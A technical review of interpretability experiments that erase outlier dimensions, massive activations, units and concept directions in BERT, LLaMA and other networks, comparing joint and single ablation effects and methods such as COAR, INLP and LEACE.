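In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) erased outlier dimensions. Each layer of BERT ends with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the representation, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each dimension by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. For most models, they defined an outlier as a dimension whose scaling factor and bias both lie at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. The standard version, BERT-base, has two outliers among its 768 dimensions, numbers 308 and 381.

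The researchers set the scaling factor and the bias of one dimension to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 24 of the model's 110 million weights. This has the same effect as setting that dimension of every layer's output to zero. They then measured the loss on masked words in Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Intact | One random dimension | Most damaging outlier | All outliers | As many random dimensions |
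|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 (2 dimensions) | 2.28 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 (2) | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 (3) | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.95 | 3.21 | 6.92 (3) | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 7.85 (2) | 2.00 |

Erasing one dimension of RoBERTa cut the geometric mean probability of the correct word from about 14% to 0.5%. Erasing one dimension of GPT-2 large had a much smaller effect, raising its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but erasing six multiplied its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300.

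The loss can rise a lot without changing many predicted labels. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the erasures on BERT-base models they had fine-tuned for classification, with five training runs per task. The table gives average accuracies.

| Task | Intact | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both | Without two random dimensions |
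|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 84.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 58.4 | 84.5 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 80.3 | 74.5 | 91.3 |
| Are two questions equivalent? (QQP) | 91.1 | 89.1 | 79.8 | 74.6 | 91.1 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 92.8 | 90.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Is one sentence a paraphrase of another? (MRPC) | 84.3 | 54.0 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 84.3 |

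On the first four tasks, erasing a single dimension caused a drop of at most about 11 points, so most predicted labels stayed the same even when the more harmful dimension was erased in all 12 layers. On the paraphrase task, the drop was 30 points, though it varied widely between runs. On MNLI, erasing both dimensions caused a drop of 26 points, while the drops from erasing each one alone add up to about 14. That excess could arise even if the two erasures' effects on the margin simply add.

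Kovaleva and colleagues found that erasing the outliers in only the first layer or only the last layer barely changed the loss, and that the damage grew as they included more layers. The headline figures for BERT come from erasing one dimension in twelve successive layers, which is a much harsher test than erasing it once.

BERT also recovers if it is fine-tuned after the outlier weights are zeroed. When Kovaleva and colleagues did this for both outlier dimensions, scores fell by 0.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the task. Fine-tuning adjusts the remaining weights and can also move the zeroed ones away from zero, unless the experimenter freezes them. In both cases, the tasks do not require these two dimensions to start with their original weights.

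The random controls in these studies match the outliers in number but not in size, so zeroing the outliers should do some extra damage, as with very active units in image classifiers. Kovaleva and colleagues partly addressed this by zeroing the 12 largest biases anywhere in the model, along with their scaling factors. The loss rose to 3.21, nearly as high as the 3.32 they report for erasing dimension 308. Zeroing twice as many weights raised it to 3.42, compared with 4.53 for erasing both outliers. They conclude that consistent position matters as well as size. However, some of the largest biases probably belong to the outlier dimensions themselves, which muddies the comparison.

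### Up to seven dimensions in larger models

The next evidence came from efforts to save memory by storing a model's numbers with 8 bits each, which allows only 256 different values. One huge number stretches the scale so far that many small ones round to zero. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) traced the failure of this method in large transformers to a few outlier dimensions. They defined an outlier dimension as one whose values reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and 6% of the token positions. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 such extreme values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions.

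Dettmers and colleagues erased activations instead of weights, setting all the outlier dimensions, at most seven, to zero before the representation entered the attention layers. They measured the effect on attention in each layer separately, so that changes in one layer could not affect the next. The largest share of attention that a position gives to any single token fell from about 40% to about 20% on average. They measured the effect on predictions by letting the changes pass through the whole model, and perplexity rose by 600–1,000%. Erasing seven random dimensions instead raised it by 0.1%.

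A 600–1,000% increase makes perplexity 7 to 11 times as high, which corresponds to a rise in loss of roughly 1.9 to 2.4. Kovaleva and colleagues measured a larger rise after erasing a single dimension of RoBERTa. Dettmers and colleagues never erased the outliers one at a time, so their result is evidence that a model depends on a small group of dimensions, but it cannot show whether any one of them is critical.

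### Massive activations

Erasing less than a whole dimension may be enough to break a model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found individual activations that exceed 100 and are at least around 1,000 times the median. Meta's LLaMA2-7B has at most four per layer, which occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533 and only at the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2.

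Sun and colleagues set these few activations to zero once, in the layer where they first appear, and changed nothing else. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, slightly below the roughly 40% expected from guessing. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, zeroing two activations raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing an equal number of median-sized activations did not hurt performance.

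This experiment is the strongest evidence that a prediction can depend on one or two dimensions. Sun and colleagues zeroed two dimensions in only one layer, which destroyed the model's predicted labels as well as its confidence. Because they zeroed both dimensions together, the experiment does not separate their contributions.

Massive activations differ from the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues studied, which are large at many positions in the text. Using that definition, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained the massive activations.

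### How a dimension without class information can be indispensable

The massive activations hardly vary from text to text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues fixed the activations at their averages, accuracy stayed at 68.94%. They conclude that the activations serve as biases, constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

A constant cannot carry information about the label, so erasing it removes none. Under the split of the loss described earlier, the whole increase is decoder mismatch, because the later layers were trained with the constant present and make poor use of the representation without it. A network can therefore need a dimension that is useless to a classifier reading that dimension alone.

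Normalization is one way the damage from erasing a single dimension can spread to the others. Many language models divide each representation by its root mean square before every attention layer. Suppose a representation has 4,096 dimensions, one with the value 2,000 and the rest with magnitude 0.2. The root mean square is about 31, so normalization shrinks each small value to 0.0064. If an experimenter sets the large value to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.2 and each small value becomes 1 after normalization, about 156 times larger than before.

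Attention is the other main route. At each position, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens, even if none of them holds anything useful, and computes a weighted sum of their value vectors. Many heads put most of the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which mainly studies the Llama and Qwen families, normalization turns the tokens that have massive activations into sparse, nearly constant vectors, allowing attention sinks to form. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens contribute almost the same vector at every position, so the sink adds a constant to the output. Without it, the heads would presumably spread their attention over ordinary words and mix in content that normally gets little weight.

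Two further experiments support this account. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token in LLaMA3 8B. This prevented the massive activations from forming, and no attention sinks appeared at any depth. Because the experiment removed the entire MLP output at that token, it connects massive activations to attention sinks but doesn't isolate the effect of a single dimension. Sun and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 with an explicit, learnable bias in each attention head. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations, so GPT-2 needs some source of a constant but not these particular dimensions.

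The outliers in BERT also seem to affect its predictions partly through attention. In an example from Puccetti and colleagues, many heads in BERT's tenth layer attended mainly to special tokens, such as the separator that marks the end of a sentence. Erasing the outliers removed this pattern. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this loss explains the drop in accuracy, but say the hypothesis needs further study.

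### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of the values in BERT's outlier dimensions depends on how common the current token was in the training text. This effect is strongest in the middle layers for dimension 381 and in the early layers for dimension 308. With the outlier dimensions erased, BERT predicted common words more often and rare ones less often.

To test whether word frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three medium-sized BERT models from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary text with a separator after every sentence, and erasing its worst outlier lowered accuracy on MNLI from 79.6% to 66.9%. For the third, they replaced many frequent words with random rare ones, and erasing its worst outlier lowered accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%. They conclude that uneven word frequencies contribute to the outliers, but acknowledge that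 replacing the words made the model worse overall, which may account for part of the difference.

The separator appeared only about a tenth as often in the second model's input as in the first's, but erasing the second model's outlier did more damage, lowering accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%. This is evidence against the separator's frequency being the main reason the outlier matters. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the second model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one.

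Outlier dimensions also occur in vision models. In a vision transformer, erasing two of them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 92.5% to 84.9%, while erasing either one alone lowered it by no more than 2 points. On CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes, erasing both lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the model can place ten classes so far apart that erasing both dimensions rarely changes the predicted label, which would mean that the margins are larger.

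*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many newer language models raise the scores of frequent tokens, and that the other dimensions together can outweigh them when a rarer token is correct. BERT, by contrast, predicted more common words without its outliers. This is probably because erasing a dimension in every layer disrupts the whole computation, so BERT defaults to common words, whereas a last-layer dimension acts directly on the scores.

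### Evidence from current models

The effect persists in some recent models but not all. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) masked the dimensions of Qwen3-8B one at a time and measured its performance on questions from a range of subjects. Most dimensions had a negligible effect, but masking the most critical one lowered performance by 51.3% on average. Masking one dimension of BERT typically causes a much smaller loss.

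*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the effects of removing the largest dimension from two language models. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in missing tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its dimension 3848 is up to five times as large as the next largest outlier at every position, and removing it made the model repeat the same tokens endlessly, whatever the prompt. Removing the largest dimension of Llama-3.1-8B caused only a minor drop in accuracy on a small set of arithmetic problems. No dimension dominates in that model, and the largest one changes from layer to layer.

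The Llama result is weaker evidence of robustness than it may appear, because the experimenters chose the dimension by its size, whereas *Embracing Anisotropy* ranked dimensions by the damage from masking them. Masking a smaller dimension of Llama-3.1-8B might do more damage.

The size of a single weight is also an unreliable guide to its importance. Yu and colleagues had identified "super weights", individual connections in the MLPs that produce extreme activations. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set previously identified super weights to zero in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. When they zeroed the largest weights in five other models, there was no measurable effect. They did not search those five for the weights that produce extreme activations, so those models may still contain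 critical weights.

In OLMo-7B, one of the affected models, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model could no longer predict text but still ranked the correct answer first for most questions. In the smaller OLMo-1B, accuracy on the same questions fell from about 61% to 27%, close to guessing.

Estimates of how much single dimensions dominate also vary between models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension accounts for 1% to 17% of the total variance, averaging about 9%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, which found massive activations in the same model. Massive activations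 often occur only at the first token, so the two studies may have measured different token positions.

Researchers have not settled how massive activations arise. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models, and proposes that the MLP of one layer produces the massive activations when the value of a single dimension passes a certain level. If that is right, a dimension could be critical because it triggers a large constant elsewhere, even if its own value is unremarkable.

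## Experiments that compare joint erasures with the sum of single ones

If the effects of single erasures always added up, an experimenter could erase each dimension separately and predict the result of erasing any set of them. Some studies of real networks found joint effects nearly equal to the sum of the single ones, others found effects well below the sum, and one found joint damage about four times the sum.

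### Fitting a linear model to random erasures

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ran the largest test, in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works on one input at a time:

1. Pick a random set that contains a fixed share of the network's units, from any layer, and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the network and record the margin of the correct class over its nearest rival.
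3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random sets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the list of erased units.

The fitted model has the form

predicted margin = b + sum of wᵢ over the units left intact

so erasing unit i lowers the prediction by wᵢ, whatever else is missing. To test the model, Shah and colleagues drew new random sets and correlated the predicted margins with the measured ones. They also tested a simpler prediction, which adds up the effects of erasing each unit alone in the intact network. The networks were two convolutional ones, whose units are feature maps, and a vision transformer, whose units are rows of weight matrices.

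| Network | Units | Share erased | Correlation, fitted model | Correlation, summed single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| | | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| | | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Vision transformer (ImageNet) | 82,944 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| | | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Each model was fitted at the smaller of the two shares. A correlation of 0.75 means the model accounts for roughly 56% of the variation in the margin across random erasures. Summed single effects account for about 27% in the same network and only about 12% in ResNet-50. Measuring each unit once therefore poorly predicts the effect of erasing a random twentieth of ResNet-50, about 1,100 feature maps.

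The fitted model does better because each coefficient wᵢ is roughly the average effect of erasing unit i when a tenth or a twentieth of the other units are already erased, rather than the effect of erasing it alone, so it includes part of the interactions. Suppose the margin is 1 if at least one of two units is intact and 0 if both are erased, and each unit is erased independently in 10% of the draws. Erasing either unit alone causes no loss, so the sum of the single effects predicts no loss from erasing both. The best linear fit predicts a loss of 0.09 for erasing one unit and 0.19 for erasing both, while the true losses are 0 and 1.

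Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would be perfect even if joint damage were always exactly twice the sum of the single effects. COAR therefore tests whether a linear formula describes random erasures, which is a weaker claim than saying that single effects add up.

Some of the unexplained variation has causes other than interactions inside the network. The margin over the nearest rival class can be non-additive because erasures change which class is the nearest rival. Sampling noise also contributes, because Shah and colleagues measured 200,000 random sets for the vision transformer, which is only 2.4 per coefficient. For ResNet-18 they measured 50,000, or about 22 per coefficient.

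The experiments erased only a small share of the units because a network that has lost too many no longer resembles the original. Erasing 15% greatly reduced the accuracy of the convolutional networks, but not of the transformer. The shares were even smaller for language models. For GPT-2 on short stories, the correlation was 0.89 with 1% of the units erased and 0.83 with 5%. The outcome measured for GPT-2 was the margin averaged over all the tokens of a story, which probably smooths out some of the nonlinearity. For Phi-2, a newer Microsoft model, answering yes-or-no questions, the corresponding correlations were 0.66 and 0.58.

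Shah and colleagues also halved the activations of the chosen ResNet-18 units instead of removing them. The correlation stayed above 0.75 for most shares of units between 1% and 40%. This fits the rule that interactions shrink faster than single effects as displacements get smaller. However, halving a value leaves its information in place, so the result does not apply to erasure.

The coefficients can also guide the choice of small sets whose erasure changes particular predictions. Erasing eight of ResNet-50's feature maps, chosen by their coefficients, lowered accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy unchanged. Erasing three others corrected the classification of a picture of a ballpoint pen that the network had labelled "keyboard". So the coefficients rank units usefully even for sets very different from the random ones. Showing that effects also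 add up in such sets would require comparing the predicted margins with the measured ones.

### Every subset of twelve units

With few enough units, an experimenter can test every combination instead of sampling. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this for groups of 12 MLP units in small language models, which gives 4,096 subsets per group. A demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, motivated the study. Removing 18 units from Qwen3-32B made it answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but nobody had reported how many of the 18 were needed to change the answer.

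In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting all 12 units to zero at the last token of the prompt lowered the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. The sum of the units' single effects predicted the effects of erasing subsets almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, slope 1.00), even though the units came from two layers. In a pilot run, none of the 4,096 subsets removed half of the margin, so none changed the label.

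The 12 units seem to carry no information specific to the question. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% at most. The values hardly varied, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. These units act as constants, like the massive activations in larger models, so the result shows that removing several constants can have additive effects. The effects may not be additive for units whose values change with the input.

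The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz overwrote 12 units with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. This adds a signal as well as removing one, so it is not strictly an erasure. Overwriting these units pushed the intermediate answer above the correct one in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while overwriting random units never did.

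Additivity was weaker here. The sum of the single effects still predicted the ordering well (R² between 0.84 and 0.90), but the slopes were 0.78 to 0.83, so erasing a subset jointly had about a fifth less effect than the sum of its members' effects. Yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed a clear interaction. These findings are compatible, because a group of 12 has 66 pairs. If the group's joint effect is 20% below the sum and the shortfall is spread evenly, each pair accounts for only about 0.4% of the joint effect. Yavuz counted an interaction only above 5%, or above three times the numerical noise if that was larger, so interactions too small to be counted can still add up to a substantial shortfall.

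Changing the answer rarely required erasing the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had 4 units in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B, and for some questions a single unit was enough. Two subsets with no unit in common could each flip the answer in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, but additive contributions would produce this pattern, since more small subsets can outweigh a small margin than a large one.

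For each question, Yavuz also selected a separate group of 12 units based on the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing the group changed what Qwen3-1.7B wrote for 8 of 11 questions. The additivity figures come from the overwritten groups, so they do not show whether effects also add up in the zeroed ones.

Yavuz's choice of units favours additivity. Six units in each group had the largest measured single effects, and the other six had the largest effects estimated from the slope of the margin. A unit that matters only after another is erased would probably meet neither criterion, so the tests were unlikely to include such backup units.

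### Joint damage above the sum

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, selected components in nearly the opposite way. Ye trained small four-layer transformers, with four attention heads and an MLP per layer, to sort lists of numbers, then tested them on lists longer than those in training. The components were whole heads and MLPs, not single dimensions. Ye ranked them by the size of their gradients, a common shortcut for estimating importance, and by the accuracy lost when each was erased. A "Gradient Bloat" is a component that ranks at least six places higher by gradient size than by accuracy lost.

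Erasing one Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and erasing all of a network's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8. Ye counted 35 Bloats among the attention heads of ten networks, or 3.5 per network, so the single effects sum to about 10.9 points and the joint damage is about 4 times that. The ratio is lower if some MLPs were also Bloats. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the damage from erasing one Bloat instead of the sum.

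A ratio of 4 would still be a large departure from additivity, but the ratio varies widely between networks. In one network, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14. With two or more Bloats, the single losses sum to at least 18, so the effect there was sub-additive. In two other networks, the joint erasure removed all the accuracy, 72 and 73 points. The ratio may understate the effect in those networks because no further loss could be measured.

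Ye suggests that the Bloats form a redundant circuit whose members compensate for one another. The results fit this, but at least two other things could explain them. A Bloat must by definition rank low in the damage it causes when erased alone, which partly explains why the sum is small. Ye also counted a sorted list as correct only if every number was right, and such a threshold can make additive effects look super-additive. Repeating the test on margins would help separate these explanations.

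*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports a smaller excess in a language model with 125 million parameters. Part of each MLP consists of logical units. Each unit computes two values, A and B, between 0 and 1 from its input and passes on the products A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). Erasing all the logical units in all 12 layers raised the loss by 5.16, about 1.5 times the sum of the increases from erasing them one layer at a time (about 3.5).

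The first layer accounted for 2.23 of that sum, and erasing the logical units of any other single layer did little harm. Some of the excess may arise because the loss is a nonlinear function of the margin, and erasing the first layer's units probably shrinks the margin a lot. The damage is also only partly specific to the logical units, since erasing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63.

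Oskin erased a first-layer unit that separates function words, such as "the", from content words, and the loss changed by less than 0.001. Projecting the corresponding direction out of the layer's whole output, which removes it from every unit that contributes to it, did 148 times as much damage as projecting out a random direction of the same size. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. The absolute damage could still be small if projecting out a random direction does almost none.

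Oskin attributes the contrast to redundancy, with each feature spread over many carriers. Many small additive contributions could produce the same contrast, because a direction combines them all. Erasing the whole layer gives better evidence of an interaction. The layer's 384 logical units have an effect of 2.23 when erased together, while their single effects would sum to less than 0.4 if each were below 0.001. But Oskin reports an effect that small for a unit chosen because it was easy to interpret, and other units may matter more.

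### Joint effects below the sum

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, reports the reverse pattern in Geneformer, a transformer that takes the activity of genes in a cell as input. Kendiukhov erased directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a representation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The experiment used eight sets of three directions and tested every combination within each set in 200 cells. In seven of the sets, all three directions were linked to the same biological process. Joint effects averaged 0.74 of the sum of the individual effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples.

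The experiment measured changes in other such directions at layer 17, so we cannot tell from the ratios whether any of the model's predictions changed. Of 5,000 cases, each pairing a set of three directions with one direction it affected, 94% were sub-additive and 7 were super-additive.

Kendiukhov and Ye both call their results redundancy, but in the two opposite senses described earlier. Kendiukhov found joint effects smaller than the sum of the single ones, which resembles the AND circuit or erasures that interrupt the same signal. Ye found joint effects larger than the sum, which resembles the OR circuit.

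The ratios may also arise partly from comparing only the sizes of the changes. Suppose that effects add perfectly, but each erasure pushes the later layers in an unrelated direction. Two equal effects at right angles then have a joint size of √2, while their separate sizes sum to 2, a ratio of 0.71. With three such effects, the ratio is √3 to 3, or 0.58. Both ratios are close to the reported figures.

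The one set that mixed two biological processes had ratios of 0.74 and 0.56, nearly the same as the others, which also suggests a general effect rather than shared content. But a general effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the three effects on a later direction had random signs, all three would have the same sign in a quarter of the cases, and those cases would look additive. Kendiukhov classed only 5.8% as additive.

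### What could explain the disagreement

| Study | What was erased | How it was chosen | Outcome | Joint effect ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yavuz, capitals | up to 12 MLP units | large single effects | margin | 1.0 |
| Yavuz, two-step questions | up to 12 MLP units (overwritten) | large single effects | margin | about 0.8 |
| Kendiukhov | 2 or 3 directions | mostly a shared biological process | internal directions | 0.74 and 0.59 |
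| Oskin | logical units in 12 layers | all of them | loss | about 1.5 |
| Ye | about 3.5 heads | small single effects for their gradients | accuracy | about 4 |

The choice of which set to erase probably matters most, because the ratio can vary just as widely within one network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) erased attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured the margin on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Erasing three heads that copy the name lowered the margin by 0.28 together, while their single erasures summed to 0.30. When their backup heads were included, making eleven in all, the joint erasure lowered it by 1.30, against a sum of 0.67. Erasing a random set of the same size was roughly additive. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that erasing a group of closely connected heads together did far more damage than the sum of the single erasures.

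How far joint damage departs from the sum also depends on the positions of the erased units. *Accordion* (2026) studied a language model that runs some of its layers twice, and removed the second run of three layers at a time. For neighbouring layers, the joint damage was 15–33% of the sum of the damage from removing each layer alone, but for layers spaced apart it was 96–103%. Random sets consist mostly of units with no close connection, so a network can look additive under random erasure and still contain sets that are far from additive.

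The number of pairs that can interact grows with the square of the number of erased units, while the number of single effects grows only in proportion to it. A group of 12 units has 66 pairs, and 5% of ResNet-50's feature maps have about 645,000. This may be why summed single effects predicted joint erasure so well for 12 units and so badly in ResNet-50, where doubling the erased share cut their correlation with the measured margins from 0.34 to 0.10.

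The experiments also used different outcome measures. Yavuz used margins, and Oskin used the loss, which exaggerates joint damage. Ye used accuracy, which can distort the comparison in either direction because it doesn't change until an answer flips and can't fall further once every answer is wrong.

The replacement value can change the size of an interaction even when the erased set and the outcome measure stay the same. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) erased three groups of attention heads in every combination. The part of the effect on the margin that single groups and pairs could not explain was 0.32 when the heads were set to their mean values and 0.60 when they were set to zero.

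### How many subsets a full test needs

Testing every combination of n dimensions takes 2ⁿ runs per input, which is manageable for Yavuz's groups of 12. A layer of 768 dimensions, the width of BERT-base, would need about 10²³¹ runs, which no computer could finish. Testing only small sets takes fewer runs, but the number still grows quickly with set size, from 294,528 pairs to 75 million triples in the same layer.

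Random sampling keeps the number of runs manageable, but it tests small combinations unevenly. If each draw erases 10% of the units, a given pair is erased in about 1% of the draws, or 500 of the 50,000 that Shah and colleagues used for ResNet-18. A given triple is erased in about 50 draws, and a given set of five probably in none. Even the effects of pairs are hard to separate, because each draw erases about 230 units and the network has 2.7 million pairs, or 53 per draw. A researcher could estimate the pairs' interactions only by assuming that nearly all of them are zero.

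Random sampling also measures the effect of erasing typical sets but gives little information about the worst ones. If 50,000 random sets of a given size all leave a label unchanged, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.006% of such sets would flip it. A layer of 256 units has about 3 × 10¹⁷ sets of ten, so more than ten trillion of them could still flip the label. Greedy deletion in AlexNet, described above, found harmful sets of ten that random deletion missed.

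Another option is to divide the units into a few groups and erase every combination of groups. *Mechanistic Tomography* did this with three groups of heads, then used the pairwise interactions between groups to help predict the effect of erasing other subsets of the heads. Three groups need only eight runs per input, but erasing whole groups does not measure interactions between units in the same group.

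A greedy search looks directly for sets of units whose joint erasure harms predictions. It measures the effect of erasing each new unit with the earlier ones already erased, so it can find a backup once it has erased the unit that the backup replaces. It can miss a pair of units when either one is enough to maintain the prediction, because erasing just one has no effect that would lead the search to select it.

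## Erasing directions fitted to a concept

Most of the tests described so far erase a network's existing coordinates, so they can miss information spread thinly over many of them. Suppose each of a layer's 100 dimensions equals 0.2 for singular nouns and −0.2 for plural ones, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that reads one dimension is right 58% of the time, while one that adds up all 100 is right 98% of the time. Setting one dimension to zero barely changes the second classifier's accuracy, and setting 50 to zero only lowers it to 92%.

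Projecting out the single direction that weights all 100 dimensions equally makes singular and plural nouns indistinguishable, while changing each dimension by only about 0.2 on average, much less than the noise. The direction has to match the concept. Random directions often matter little, as Zhou and colleagues found when they rotated the representations of image classifiers. Researchers therefore usually fit the direction to examples labelled with the concept.

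### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Project out the direction that its weights define. A classifier with several classes has a set of weights for each, and the projection removes all of these directions.
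3. Train a new linear classifier on the projected representations and project out its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors for which its weighted sums are all zero, so projecting representations onto it removes everything that classifier uses. Each new classifier is trained on the projected representations, so its directions are perpendicular to those of the earlier classifiers. The whole series is therefore equivalent to one projection, and each round removes one dimension if the concept has two classes.

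Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier could at first tell the male and female words apart perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy fell to 49.3%. Fitting the directions also worked better than choosing them by hand. Removing ten INLP directions lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten differences between pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered it only to 80.7%.

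The researchers concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in these vectors, but the number of rounds needed to hide a concept depends on the procedure as well as the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, based on each class's average vector, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

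A small example shows why INLP can need extra rounds. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by (2, 2), and the noise has a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 4 in the second. The best linear classifier gives the first dimension four times the weight of the second because it is less noisy. Projecting out (4, 1) leaves a difference of about (−0.35, 1.41) between the averages, so a second classifier can still separate the classes. Projecting out (1, 1), the direction of the difference itself, makes the averages equal.

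### LEACE and its guarantee

Linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept exactly when every class has the same average representation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove this in *LEACE* for classifiers trained with any convex loss, including the usual logarithmic loss. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class average. With a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at the average score. So if all classes share one average, no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than the best one that ignores its input.

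Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least in mean squared distance. It comes from a formula, with no repeated training. For a concept with two classes, the formula reduces to

new h = h − δ × [w·(h − μ)] / (w·δ)

where μ is the average of all representations, δ is the difference between the class averages, and w holds the weights of the best least-squares predictor of the concept. LEACE measures the concept along w but subtracts it along δ. In the example above, with equally common classes, w is proportional to (4, 1) and δ is (2, 2). The average squared change is then 3.6, compared with 4.5 for projecting out δ at right angles. Since LEACE measures from μ, it resembles replacing a dimension with its mean more than setting it to zero.

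*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-class concept. The limit for a concept with k classes is k − 1 directions.

The guarantee applies only to convex losses, and accuracy is not one, so a linear classifier may still detect the concept after erasure. Suppose a dimension is always 0 for class A, while for class B it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so the condition holds. Yet if the classes are equally common, a threshold at 0.5 labels 95% of cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly points out that equal averages do not force AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, down to 0.5, the value for guessing. This matters for erasure experiments because a predicted label also depends on which side of a threshold a score falls.

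### Amnesic probing

A linear classifier trained on a network's representations can show that they contain a concept, but not that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a concept by erasing it with INLP and measuring how well the network still did its own task. They erased six grammatical and semantic properties from the last layer of BERT, just before it predicts words, and kept the rest of BERT fixed. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

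| Property | Classes | Directions removed | Linear classifier's accuracy on the property, before erasure (%) | Word prediction, random directions removed (%) | Word prediction, property erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 41 | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 45 | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
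| Named entity | 19 | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
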